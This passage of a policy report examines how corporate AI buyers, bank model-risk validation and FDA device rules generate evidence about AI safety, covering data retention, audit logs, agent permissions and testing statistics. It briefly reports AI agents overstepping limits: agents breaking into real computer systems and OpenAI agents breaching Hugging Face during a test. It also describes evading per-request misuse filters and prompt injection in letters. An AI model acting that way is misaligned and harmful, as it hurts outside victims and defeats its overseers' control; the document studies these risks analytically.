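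These surveys do not measure how much extra a company would pay for a safer model. The Census questionnaire includes an option for firms that find AI too expensive, but no question about what they would pay for it. A direct test would offer purchasing managers two versions of the same assistant, one with a lower tested error rate, and vary the price difference until half of them chose the cheaper version. British spending figures suggest that many firms have little money to spend on a safer version. Among firms that used or planned to use AI and could estimate their spending, the median for 2024 was £2,000, and 27% of current users had spent nothing. Small customers like these are unlikely to negotiate over safety and will mostly get the safety properties that large customers have already obtained.

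### Which worries delay a purchase

Confidentiality and legal uncertainty are the concerns most likely to delay purchases. Among European firms that considered AI but did not adopt it, more than half cited confidentiality and more than half cited legal uncertainty. In Britain, 43% of firms that planned to adopt AI said unclear regulation was holding them back, compared with 28% of all firms. The first figure matters more here because those firms already want the product. One architecture practice asked who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building design. A developer can address some of these concerns in a contract, but it cannot control what the law will be.

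Security seems to delay agents more than chatbots. Of the British firms asked about agents, 32% reported significant barriers to using them, compared with 18% for text generation. These barriers include cost and skills as well as security. An agent with access to a company's files can do more damage than a chatbot that only drafts text. The company itself would suffer most of that damage, so developers can expect some reward for making agents more secure against attacks on their customers.

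Inaccuracy mostly affects how companies use AI and what they ask of suppliers, rather than whether they buy. Almost a third of McKinsey's 2025 respondents had experienced inaccuracy, yet the share of organisations using AI stayed at nearly nine in ten the following year. Companies deal with errors by paying people to check the output, and a more accurate model would save them some of that money. In Deloitte's survey, 77% of companies also called the location of AI development a key factor in choosing technology. Buyers can write demands like these into contracts, which the next section examines.

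Harm to outsiders hardly appears in the surveys. Of the ten reasons on the Census Bureau's list, only bias is mainly about harm to other people. None covers the chance that the same model might help a criminal attack a hospital. Businesses may still worry about harms the list omits, but when British interviewers asked an open question about the risks of AI to society as a whole, businesses talked mainly about job losses, less human contact and too much reliance on AI.

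The surveys cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, only where it affects the buyer. McKinsey's 2026 survey asked whether organisations were working to reduce "unauthorized or unintended action" by AI. The 6% of respondents whose organisations gain most from AI were much more likely than others to be doing this. These organisations have good reason to stop an agent from deleting their records or sending money to the wrong account. A company would also care if its agent broke into a stranger's computers and the stranger could trace the attack and sue. The surveys contain no evidence that companies would pay a developer to prevent loss of control that doesn't affect them.

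## How company purchasing produces logs, data controls and contract terms

Suppose an insurance company wants an AI assistant for its 3,000 claims handlers, who will paste medical reports and bank details into it. A leak would expose customers' private information and could lead to fines. The purchasing department can't test a large model thoroughly, but it has bought software for decades and knows which documents, settings and promises to ask for.

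### Questionnaires and certificates

The insurer's security team starts with a questionnaire, often hundreds of questions long, about how the supplier encrypts files, vets staff and responds to break-ins. Suppliers with thousands of customers prefer to publish their answers once. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists CSA STAR among the standards the company aligns its practices with. In that scheme, cloud suppliers publish their answers to a common questionnaire.

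American buyers usually ask for a SOC 2 report too. An accounting firm examines the supplier's controls, such as the routine for closing a departing employee's account, against up to five criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Buyers prefer a Type 2 report because it covers whether the controls worked over a period of months, while a Type 1 report covers only their design on one date. OpenAI has a Type 2 report on its business products and its API, the interface through which customers' own software calls a model. The report covers every criterion except processing integrity, which concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately.

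ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. To certify a company, an outside body checks that it has an AI policy, has made named people responsible for it, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. OpenAI's management system under this standard covers both its consumer and business products.

The insurer may also want a recent penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into the supplier's systems. Buyers typically receive a summary of what the testers attacked, what they found and whether the supplier fixed it. These tests mostly target the accounts and servers around a model. The insurer would have to ask separately for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke the model itself into harmful behaviour.

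### Promises about data

The insurer's lawyers then ask what happens to the text that staff type in. OpenAI has not trained on data sent to its API since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* contains a similar commitment. The insurer cannot watch a supplier's training runs, so it relies on audits, the threat of a lawsuit and the supplier's fear of losing business.

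Some customers also want to choose where the supplier stores their data. OpenAI charges 10% extra for this on eligible models released since March 5, 2026, so an insurer spending $2 million a year on them would pay another $200,000. Customers who pay the surcharge value local storage at 10% of their bill or more, a kind of figure the surveys lack. How many customers pay it cannot be inferred from the price alone.

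The surcharge may buy less than it first appears to, because OpenAI offers local storage but not local processing for Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, India, Singapore and South Korea. The model may therefore still process a British claimant's file abroad.

The strictest data term is zero data retention, under which the supplier does not store prompts or answers after responding. OpenAI normally keeps them for up to 30 days in logs it uses to detect abuse, and customers need OpenAI's approval to be exempt. Approved customers become responsible for making sure their own users follow the company's policies.

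### Permissions, logs and the signature

Role-based permissions give each employee only the access the job requires. A claims handler might be able to question the assistant about open claims, while only a supervisor can read other people's conversations. Vendors can demonstrate the settings as evidence. Anthropic's sales page *Claude Enterprise* says that administrators can manage access and employee departures in one place, and that the product meets the retention, access and audit policies "that typically block adoption". This is advertising, but it suggests that Anthropic built these features to win approval from purchasing departments.

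Audit logs let a company reconstruct what a system did, on what data and on whose authority. OpenAI supplies workspace logs to customers on its Enterprise and Edu plans, who can connect them to tools for gathering legal evidence, preventing data leaks and detecting attacks. Small firms on cheaper plans do not get this service.

Anthropic keeps the activity feed in a similar service for six years. By default, it keeps transcripts of coding and office sessions run on employees' own machines for the same period. The service does not capture those local sessions when zero data retention applies to them, so an insurer that chooses zero retention to protect its claimants would have to make its own record for examiners.

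The contract usually includes an indemnity, the supplier's promise to pay if somebody sues the customer over a specified matter, commonly copyright infringement in the model's output. Indemnities rarely cover wrong answers. If an insurer's claims handler rejects a valid claim because the assistant misread a medical report, the insurer will probably bear the cost.

Buyers also want notice before a model changes, since a new version can answer the same questions differently. OpenAI offers dated versions of its models, so customers can keep using the version they tested until OpenAI retires it. Notice is harder to guarantee in an emergency. GitHub (2026) made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 available in its coding assistant on June 9 and suspended access on June 12 after an announcement from Anthropic. Other Claude models remained available, so customers with a tested fallback would have faced less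 disruption than those that had moved everything to Fable 5.

### What changes when the product is an agent

Now suppose the insurer wants an agent that can pay small claims without a handler. Because the agent can send money itself, the insurer wants to limit and record its actions as well as protect data.

The agent needs its own identity. If it borrows a handler's password, the payment log will show the handler's name, and nobody can shut the agent out without locking out the handler. It also needs limited permissions, such as read access to claims files and authority to pay up to £500. A person must approve larger payments. Each action should leave a record of the instruction, the model version, the data the agent read, the request it sent to the payment system, the result and the approver. A language model may respond differently if run again, so "replaying" a decision means reading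 these recorded steps in order.

Lawyers are turning such limits into contract language. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) advises banks on contracts for agents, following guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks. The law firm recommends a "delegation of authority" that lists what an agent may and may not do. For example, a customer service agent might be allowed to answer account questions and book appointments, but not to waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability. The contract should name the systems the agent can use and the exact threshold at which it must ask a person, so that the bank can test both.

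Mayer Brown also suggests a compromise in which the supplier warrants that the agent will stay within its limits and reports every action outside them, but owes compensation only for serious breaches. It recommends a formal change procedure for any expansion of the agent's access or autonomy. These are a law firm's recommendations, not the regulator's requirements, and they don't show how many suppliers agree to such terms.

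Agents also make zero retention harder, because an agent that works for hours has to store its progress somewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude the agents they host from zero retention, although Anthropic makes an exception for customers who store the transcripts themselves.

### What zero retention leaves behind

The table shows what each developer can still hold when a customer has a zero-retention agreement, under the terms of late 2026.

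| Type of data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and answers | No storage | No storage |
| Content that safety systems flag | Storage and staff review possible where OpenAI has withdrawn zero retention from a customer for a given model | Storage possible for up to two years |
| Ordinary use of the most capable models | No storage, unless OpenAI withdraws zero retention | 30 days, unless Anthropic authorises an exception |
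| Uploaded files | Until deletion or expiry | Until deletion or expiry |
| Sessions of agents the developer hosts | Until deletion | Until deletion |

OpenAI also keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. It can withdraw zero retention to investigate severe risks, but it must first tell the customer in writing, which would warn a customer who was planning an attack.

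Staff can also accidentally use features that the agreement doesn't cover. When an Anthropic customer with a zero-retention agreement uses a feature that stores data, such as file uploads, the API accepts the request and the feature's own retention rules apply. Under Anthropic's arrangement for American health data, the API generally rejects requests that use features outside the agreement. The second design would be safer for an insurer, which could ask for it.

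### Confidentiality against misuse detection

Deleting everything protects the insurer's claimants, but it also destroys evidence of misuse. An attacker can split a job into dozens of harmless-looking requests and spread them over several accounts, so a filter that checks one request at a time may miss the pattern. Anthropic gave this reason when it released Fable 5 in June 2026 and required 30 days of retention, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company predicted the rule would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

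Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 within about a day because of the retention rule, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (2026), which cites The Verge. Anthropic's competitors did not adopt a similar rule. In August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering it for its most capable models. About two weeks later, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor without retention until it had finished a new monitoring system. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models under the old rule.

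This is a clear case of negative willingness to pay. The rule existed largely to protect third parties, customers disliked it, and it lasted less than three months in its original form. However, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that most customers saw the value of retention and mainly objected to another company holding the data. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the system it designed with more than 100 customers is consistent with that claim.

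Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer stores 30 days of prompts and answers in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys. The cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks, for about 15 minutes at a time. If the software finds something, it alerts both Anthropic and the customer, but only the customer can access the related data, and the customer decides what to do. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

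OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across requests without letting staff read the content. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a problem, which it can use to decide whether to act against an account.

Neither design fully restores what the 30-day rule provided. From September until the new system opened for public testing on November 23, eligible customers could use Anthropic's most capable general model without the long-term monitoring that Anthropic had called necessary. Filters still checked each request, but Anthropic had argued that they were not enough. The test version covers requests to the model but not automatically uploaded files, batches of requests or sessions of hosted agents, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

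The arrangement also leaves the investigation to the customer. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says that zero retention shifts the burden of gathering evidence rather than removing it. An insurer has a strong reason to investigate an alert about a stolen password, since the insurer is the victim. It has less reason if an employee appears to be using the assistant to attack a stranger and an investigation would create embarrassing evidence. Separate storage for each customer may also make it harder to link the parts of an attack spread across several companies' accounts.

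These stored records cannot replace an audit log either. Exame reports that the customer's staff cannot read them directly because the system saves them in a protected format. The insurer would still need a separate log to explain to a claimant why the agent refused to pay.

OpenAI is testing Private Inference, a stricter form of confidentiality that would hide prompts and answers from the company even while the model processes them. It runs the model inside isolated hardware with access controls that outsiders can verify, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). The less a developer can see of prompts and answers, the more the public depends on automated checks working properly and on customers acting on the alerts.

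### What buyers learn about the model itself

A buyer could collect every certificate described above and still know little about how the model behaves. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover the supplier's routines, and neither sets a maximum error rate or limits what a model may do. OpenAI lists both on its site, yet The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that in August 2026 the company was rewriting its safety rules after the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's own agents had carried out that attack during a security test. The breach doesn't mean the auditors made a mistake, because their job was to examine the company's routines, not to test how its agents behave.

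Developers publish system cards, which report how a new model performed in safety tests, and outside organisations publish their own evaluations of model behaviour. There is little direct evidence that companies use either when choosing a model. The official surveys mostly asked why firms avoided AI, not how they compared suppliers.

The indirect evidence suggests that data terms get more attention. Microsoft reportedly acted on a storage rule almost as soon as Anthropic announced it. Willing's list of questions for buyers covers logs, human access, encryption keys and legal jurisdiction, but not error rates or unauthorised actions. The customer concerns that Anthropic reports are also about monitoring, storage and who reviews the flags, although Anthropic was consulting customers about retention, so it would have heard most about that.

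Spending data cannot settle whether safety results affect what companies buy. Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI during 2026 among companies that use both, and in July it disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents. But customers were also complaining about prices and data retention in those months, and any of these could explain the loss. A better test would track large accounts before and after a developer published a bad safety result while its prices and data terms stayed the same.

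## Banks and the validation of models

Most companies have little practice at testing the AI they buy. Banks have more, because for decades they have used statistical formulas to decide who gets a loan, value bonds and flag suspicious payments. Bankers call these formulas models, and the agencies that supervise banks call the danger of a wrong or misused model "model risk". Banks control this risk mainly through validation, which is independent testing of whether a model is fit for a stated use. Validation lets a buyer raise observability by its own effort, so if any companies can tell a developer exactly which errors to remove, banks should be able to.

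### How a bank checks a model

Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates each loan applicant's chance of default. The bank first records the model in an inventory, which has enough information about each model to show what could go wrong with it.

The bank then ranks the model by the consequences of failure, a step bankers call tiering. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the current American text, a model's importance depends on its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. A model that affects billions in mortgages needs a thorough review. For a model that predicts branch visits, the bank may only need to list it and check occasionally that nobody has started using it for something more important.

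Reviewers next examine conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, data and assumptions make sense. They might find that the model's data includes only loans from years when house prices were rising. They can also change an applicant's income slightly and see whether the estimate jumps, which would suggest that the model is unstable.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the model predicts that 200 of 10,000 new loans will default. If loans defaulted independently, the number of defaults would fall between about 173 and 227 in 95% of cases. Real loans tend to go bad together in a recession, so the true range is wider, but 320 defaults would still call for an investigation. Back-testing is outcomes analysis on a period that the builders did not use to develop the model.

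Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model. One useful signal is how often staff override it. If loan officers often reverse the model's decisions and turn out to be right, the model probably needs rebuilding, according to *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's version of the older American guidance.

At every stage, people who did not build the model must be able to criticise it and get it changed. Supervisors call this effective challenge, and it requires expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to be heard. The FDIC warns against relying on the model's users for this challenge, since they rarely question an error that benefits them. For example, a loan officer whose bonus depends on lending more has little reason to report that the model approves loans too easily.

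### The American guidance of 2011 and 2026

These steps come from *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued on April 4, 2011, and the FDIC adopted in 2017. The guidance called for banks to review every model at least once a year and to validate models they bought just as they validated their own.

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a new text, issued as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) cites fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as the reasons for the change. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It no longer calls for a yearly review, and lets the frequency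 of validation depend on the model and its use. It also endorses tiering, and the consultancy Protiviti (2026) notes that the 2011 guidance offered no method for this.

The most important change for AI is a footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI from the scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The 2011 guidance did not mention them, but Protiviti reads its broad definition of a model as implicitly covering them. Older kinds of machine learning, such as a program that scores payments for fraud, remain in scope.

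The agencies also stated that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A bank can therefore skip a recommended step without penalty, but the agencies can still act against it for losses that might follow, if it breaks the law or manages its models so poorly that it becomes unsafe. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported that the request was still only a plan in July. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that bankers would have to resolve the questions about AI agents on their own.

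### What American examiners ask about agents

Supervisors kept asking banks about AI after removing it from the guidance. By October 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC were questioning banks of all sizes, in writing and verbally, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The agencies asked what limits banks place on agents, who monitors and approves the agents' actions, whether banks can trace an agent's decisions afterwards, how they would shut an agent down, and whether they use Chinese-developed models. The sources said the agencies were still gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

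On November 4 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. Its title comes from the term that an executive order had introduced for AI a few weeks earlier. The framework has sixteen components grouped into six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

A bank could apply these to an agent that settles complaints. Under purpose, it might write down which accounts the agent can open and the largest refund it can pay. Under risk, it would consider how much harm a wrong refund or a wrongly closed complaint would do, and whether the bank could reverse it. Control covers restrictions on the agent's access, and oversight covers who watches it and answers for it. For resilience, the bank would plan how to stop the agent and keep handling complaints without it. Assurance is the evidence that all this works, including tests and records.

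The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences grow, even when the technology is simple. A basic program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for sorting uses into four tiers: the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, the effect on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance, which includes whether the model came from outside.

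The OCC also distinguishes a person who approves each action from one who watches the agent work and can intervene. Either kind of oversight can fail. An employee who approves 400 refunds a day by clicking a button is not checking them. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* stresses that a reviewer needs the time, knowledge and authority to say no.

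The framework creates no requirements. According to Steptoe, the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, and most of the framework's suggestions describe what a bank "may" or "could" do. Banks will still read it because it indicates what an examiner is likely to ask. But a bank that wants test results from an AI developer cannot cite a rule requiring the bank to have them.

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

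Other supervisors kept generative AI within their general approach to models or wrote guidelines for AI as a whole. The table shows their approaches alongside the American documents.

| Document | Institutions | Generative AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Excluded | In effect since April 2026, with no criticism for non-compliance |
| US, OCC examiner framework | National banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks | Main subject | Published November 2026, with no new requirements |
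| UK, SS1/23 | Banks that calculate capital with their own models | Included, like any other model | In effect since May 2024 |
| Canada, Guideline E-23 | All federally regulated financial institutions | Included, as a form of AI | Final text September 2025, in effect from May 2027 |
| Singapore, AI risk guidelines | All financial institutions | Included, along with agents | Draft published November 2025 |

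The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued the British statement. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) limits the statement to banks with permission to use internal models, although the PRA expects every bank to manage the risks of its models. According to Financial Institutions News, the principles apply whatever technology a model uses, but the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI. Lagan explains in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* that the PRA tightened the regime in April 2026 by bringing these banks' stress-testing models under the same statement.

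Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model, so a Canadian bank will have to list a chatbot in its model inventory. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed that institutions rank each AI use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it.

Bringing generative AI under the rules does not give banks a way to test it. At a meeting in October 2025, heads of model risk described gaps in how their banks classify, list, monitor and validate AI (Oliver Wyman, 2025). Several firms told the supervisor that their traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread (Bank of England, *Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). Most participants in the Bank's roundtables did not yet see a need for detailed AI rules, according to a letter reproduced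 by RegAlert, though firms that find a rule hard to meet have an obvious reason not to ask for a more detailed one.

### What 300 clean tests prove

A bank can still learn a good deal by testing an assistant from the outside. Suppose testers have the assistant answer 300 randomly chosen past complaints, and specialists who read the answers find no serious error, such as telling a customer who is owed a refund that nothing is due.

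If the assistant made a serious error in 1% of cases, the chance of 300 clean answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If the bank sees 300 clean answers, it can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. In general, after n tests without an error, the bank finds the upper limit on the error rate p by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

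The result is less comforting for a bank that handles 50,000 complaints a year, since a 1% error rate would mean 500 serious errors. The true figure may be zero, but the tests cannot rule out a few hundred. A single error among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

Testing for rarer failures quickly becomes impractical. It takes 3,000 tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in a thousand, and about 3 million to show that it is below one in a million. If a specialist needs ten minutes to judge each answer, 3 million tests would occupy about 280 people for a year. A one-in-a-million failure hardly matters in complaint handling, but it could matter for an agent that makes millions of payments.

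The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the testers wrote 30 complaints and reworded each one ten times, and the assistant tends to get all versions of a complaint right or all wrong, they have done closer to 30 tests than 300, and the upper limit is almost 10%. Random sampling is even less useful against fraudsters. A customer might hide an instruction to the assistant in a complaint letter, which is known as prompt injection, and keep trying new wordings until one works. The bank can learn little about how long that would take from the error rate on ordinary letters.

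### Where validation breaks down for a bought-in model

All the checks described so far test the assistant from outside. With a base model from an AI developer, the bank has little choice, because it cannot see the training data or question the people who trained the model. RiskSpan's *Validating Vendor Models* listed unavailable developers, code, documentation and development data as obstacles to validating older bought-in models. The supplier of a credit score can at least explain which factors raise or lower it, but nobody can yet explain in a comparable way why a large language model produced a particular sentence.

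The missing data also weakens outcomes analysis. Back-testing requires cases that the builders did not use, and a bank cannot know whether the model saw published complaints in training. The bank's own confidential complaints are safer test material, but they take more work to prepare because specialists have to decide the right answer to each one.

Updates cause another problem, because three hundred clean tests are evidence about only one version of the model. The bank may have reason to expect similar results from a new version, but it has no test results for it yet. OpenAI offers dated versions, so a bank can keep using the tested one for a while. But many banks get AI inside other software, and the supplier may change the underlying model without changing the contract, according to an article in National Law Review. Steptoe adds that testing at a single point in time may not be enough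 even when the model stays the same, since new instructions can change how it behaves.

The broadest difficulty in validating an assistant is its open-ended use. A credit model produces one number, and within a few years the bank knows whether the borrower paid. An assistant can answer questions about anything from fees to a dead relative's account, and most customers who get a bad answer never report it. Banks can measure some outcomes, such as reopened complaints, but these measures exclude customers who believed a wrong answer and gave up. A bank can reduce the problem by restricting the assistant to a few tasks, which the OCC's emphasis on a defined purpose encourages.

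Several assistants in the same bank may also share a base model and fail together. Benchmarking, the older practice of comparing a model's outputs with those of an alternative, does not help if both run on the same base model. In Britain, the AI Consortium, a group of officials and firms, is studying the risks of depending on a few outside model providers, according to Financial Institutions News.

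### Does bank demand reach the developer?

Engineers call the layer between the base model and the customer a wrapper. It includes the bank's instructions to the model, the documents the model can consult, filters, payment limits and human approval. Most of the controls that the OCC describes can go there. The bank can cap refunds at £500, log each action or switch the agent off without a developer's cooperation.

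The wrapper is often the cheapest place to fix errors too. If the assistant might make serious errors in up to 1% of replies, and an employee who checks every reply before it goes out catches nine errors in ten, the upper limit drops to 0.1%. At two minutes a reply, checking 50,000 replies takes about 1,700 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for one person. Hiring that person is far easier for a bank than persuading a developer to retrain its model, and the benefit goes only to that bank's customers. These figures are invented, and a tired reviewer would catch fewer errors, but the bank's costs would have to rise a great deal before asking for retraining became cheaper.

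Banks were among the customers whose difficulties led Anthropic to relax its data retention rule for Fable 5. There seems to be no public case of a bank's validation results leading a developer to retrain a base model. Such cases may exist without being public, since banks and developers have reasons to keep them private. JPMorgan's partnership with OpenAI, for example, could give the bank a direct way to report errors.

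Confidentiality makes this kind of feedback harder to give. The failed tests most useful to a developer often contain real customers' details, and banks negotiate contracts that keep those details from the developer. A bank could write fictional versions of the failures, but it would be paying staff to improve a product its competitors also use.

Banks are most likely to influence the base model through their contracts with AI providers. Mayer Brown tells providers that these contracts may be judged by what the banks need to show examiners. Lawyers writing in National Law Review advise banks to seek advance notice of model changes, rights to test and clear responsibility for errors. It is unknown how many banks have won such terms. Advance notice lets a bank test a new version before customers use it. This does not itself improve the model, but a developer that expects such tests has some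 reason to avoid releasing a version that does worse.

Supervisors' questions can also influence which developer a bank chooses. A bank that expects an examiner to ask about Chinese models may avoid them, which favors developers based elsewhere regardless of their models' error rates.

Developers would probably face stronger pressure to reduce error rates if all banks asked them for the same evidence. A developer could then publish test results for each dated version on a shared set of banking tasks, much as cloud suppliers publish their answers to the standard security questionnaire. A single bank has little power to demand this. Supervisors could create the demand by asking every bank for the same evidence, but so far American supervisors have only gathered information, and the OCC has left banks to decide what evidence they need.

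Banks have more reason to press developers directly about prompt injection than about any other failure. They lose the money if an attack succeeds, and a wrapper can only limit what a deceived agent does. The agent still has to read letters from strangers, and only a change to the model makes it less likely to obey instructions in them.

The 2026 guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and banks validate a model by testing whether it performs as expected in their business. Even if a bank did this perfectly, a base model could pass every test and still cause harm outside the bank.

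## Medical devices and the evidence required before sale

Banks test the AI they buy, but companies that sell medical devices have to test their own products and usually have to satisfy a regulator before the first sale. Hospitals therefore get some evidence without having to negotiate for it.

### How software becomes a medical device

American law's broad definition of a medical device includes any software whose maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these products and relies heavily on the manufacturer's intended-use statement, which describes what the product does, which patients it is for and who should use it. The FDA also considers labels, advertising and the product's functions, according to JD Supra's *(Don't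 Fear) the Regulator* (2026).

If a company that sells a program for tidying up doctors' notes starts advertising that the program spots early signs of sepsis, the program will probably become a medical device, even if its code has not changed. The intended use also determines what the company must prove. A manufacturer that names only adults with type 2 diabetes as the intended patients does not need evidence about children.

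IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) describes three routes a manufacturer can take to bring a device to market. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and typically requires clinical evidence about the device itself. The De Novo route is for devices of low to moderate risk that have no comparable product on the market. Under the third route, 510(k), the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness.

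Among AI devices authorised through 2023, 96.7% came through 510(k), 2.9% through De Novo and 0.4% through premarket approval. So for nearly all of them, the central question was whether the product was similar enough to an older one. A device can pass that test without anyone having measured whether patients do better with it.

### A diabetes app as an example

UpDoc, a Californian company, makes an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A clinician sets the starting dose, maximum dose, blood glucose target and rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by typing or talking, and the software works out the next instruction from the clinician's rules.

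The FDA received the application on September 29, 2025 and cleared the product 85 days later, according to *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025). The predicate device was d-Nav, an older system for the same patients. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The company instead submitted software tests, a risk analysis, cybersecurity documents and studies that tested whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely.

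UpDoc also obtained a predetermined change control plan, an agreement on which later changes a manufacturer may make without returning to the FDA each time. Its plan covers changes such as new insulin products, more languages and data from other glucose monitors. Every change must pass all automated tests and leave the fixed dosing logic intact, and data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. IntuitionLabs reports that, in one industry count, 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan.

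These plans give hospitals advance agreement on what may change and how the supplier will test it, which banks struggle to get from AI suppliers. But UpDoc's published plan doesn't list replacing an underlying language model as a permitted change. A manufacturer that builds on another company's model would have to assess such a replacement separately, and file a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

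### Does any authorised device use a language model?

The FDA's list of AI devices, as updated on September 4, 2026, had 1,614 entries and covered decisions up to June 29. About three quarters are in radiology. The FDA compiles the list by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and warns that it is incomplete.

Officially, none of these devices uses generative AI. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive in September that the FDA had not yet authorised such a device. But in June, UpDoc (2026) announced clearance of what it called the first medical software with patient-facing large language models. The FDA's decision summary describes a "Conversation Service" but does not mention a language model.

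Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) offers a plausible way to reconcile the two claims. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, thinks a language model probably handles the conversation and passes structured facts to ordinary dosing software. It was unsure whether UpDoc's announcement referred to the 2025 clearance or a newer one. If its reading is right, a cleared device may already contain a language model, but the FDA has not cleared a language model to make the medical decision.

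The model still poses some risk in this design. A patient might say, "I took twelve units, no, ten", and the model might record twelve instead of ten. The dosing software would then apply the clinician's rules correctly to the wrong number. Innolitics considers such extraction errors the main danger in this kind of product.

Software that drafts whole radiology reports would give a generative model a larger role. The FDA has granted several such products "breakthrough" status, which brings faster review. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this status is not permission to sell.

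### How good the evidence is

A review in JAMA Health Forum covered 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. Only 1.6%, or about 11 devices, cited data from a randomised trial, and fewer than 1% reported patients' health outcomes. Manufacturers eventually recalled 5.8%, or about 40 devices, mostly because of software defects. These figures come from IntuitionLabs' summary of the review.

The FDA cautions that its public summaries omit most of what companies submit, so some devices may have better evidence than the review could find. A randomised trial would also be excessive for software that only measures heart size on a scan. But hospitals mostly see the same summaries as the researchers, so a manufacturer that ran a careful trial and left it out of the summary would have trouble getting credit for it from buyers.

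Even a good published performance figure is an estimate. Suppose a manufacturer tests software for detecting lung disease on 100 patients who have the disease, and the software flags 90 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, is 90% in this sample. The true figure could be higher or lower, because another 100 patients might have given a slightly different result.

The Wilson interval, a standard method, contains every true sensitivity p for which 90 out of 100 would not be a surprising result. Its ends are the solutions of |0.90 − p| = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100), where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The manufacturer can therefore reasonably claim a sensitivity between about 83% and 94%.

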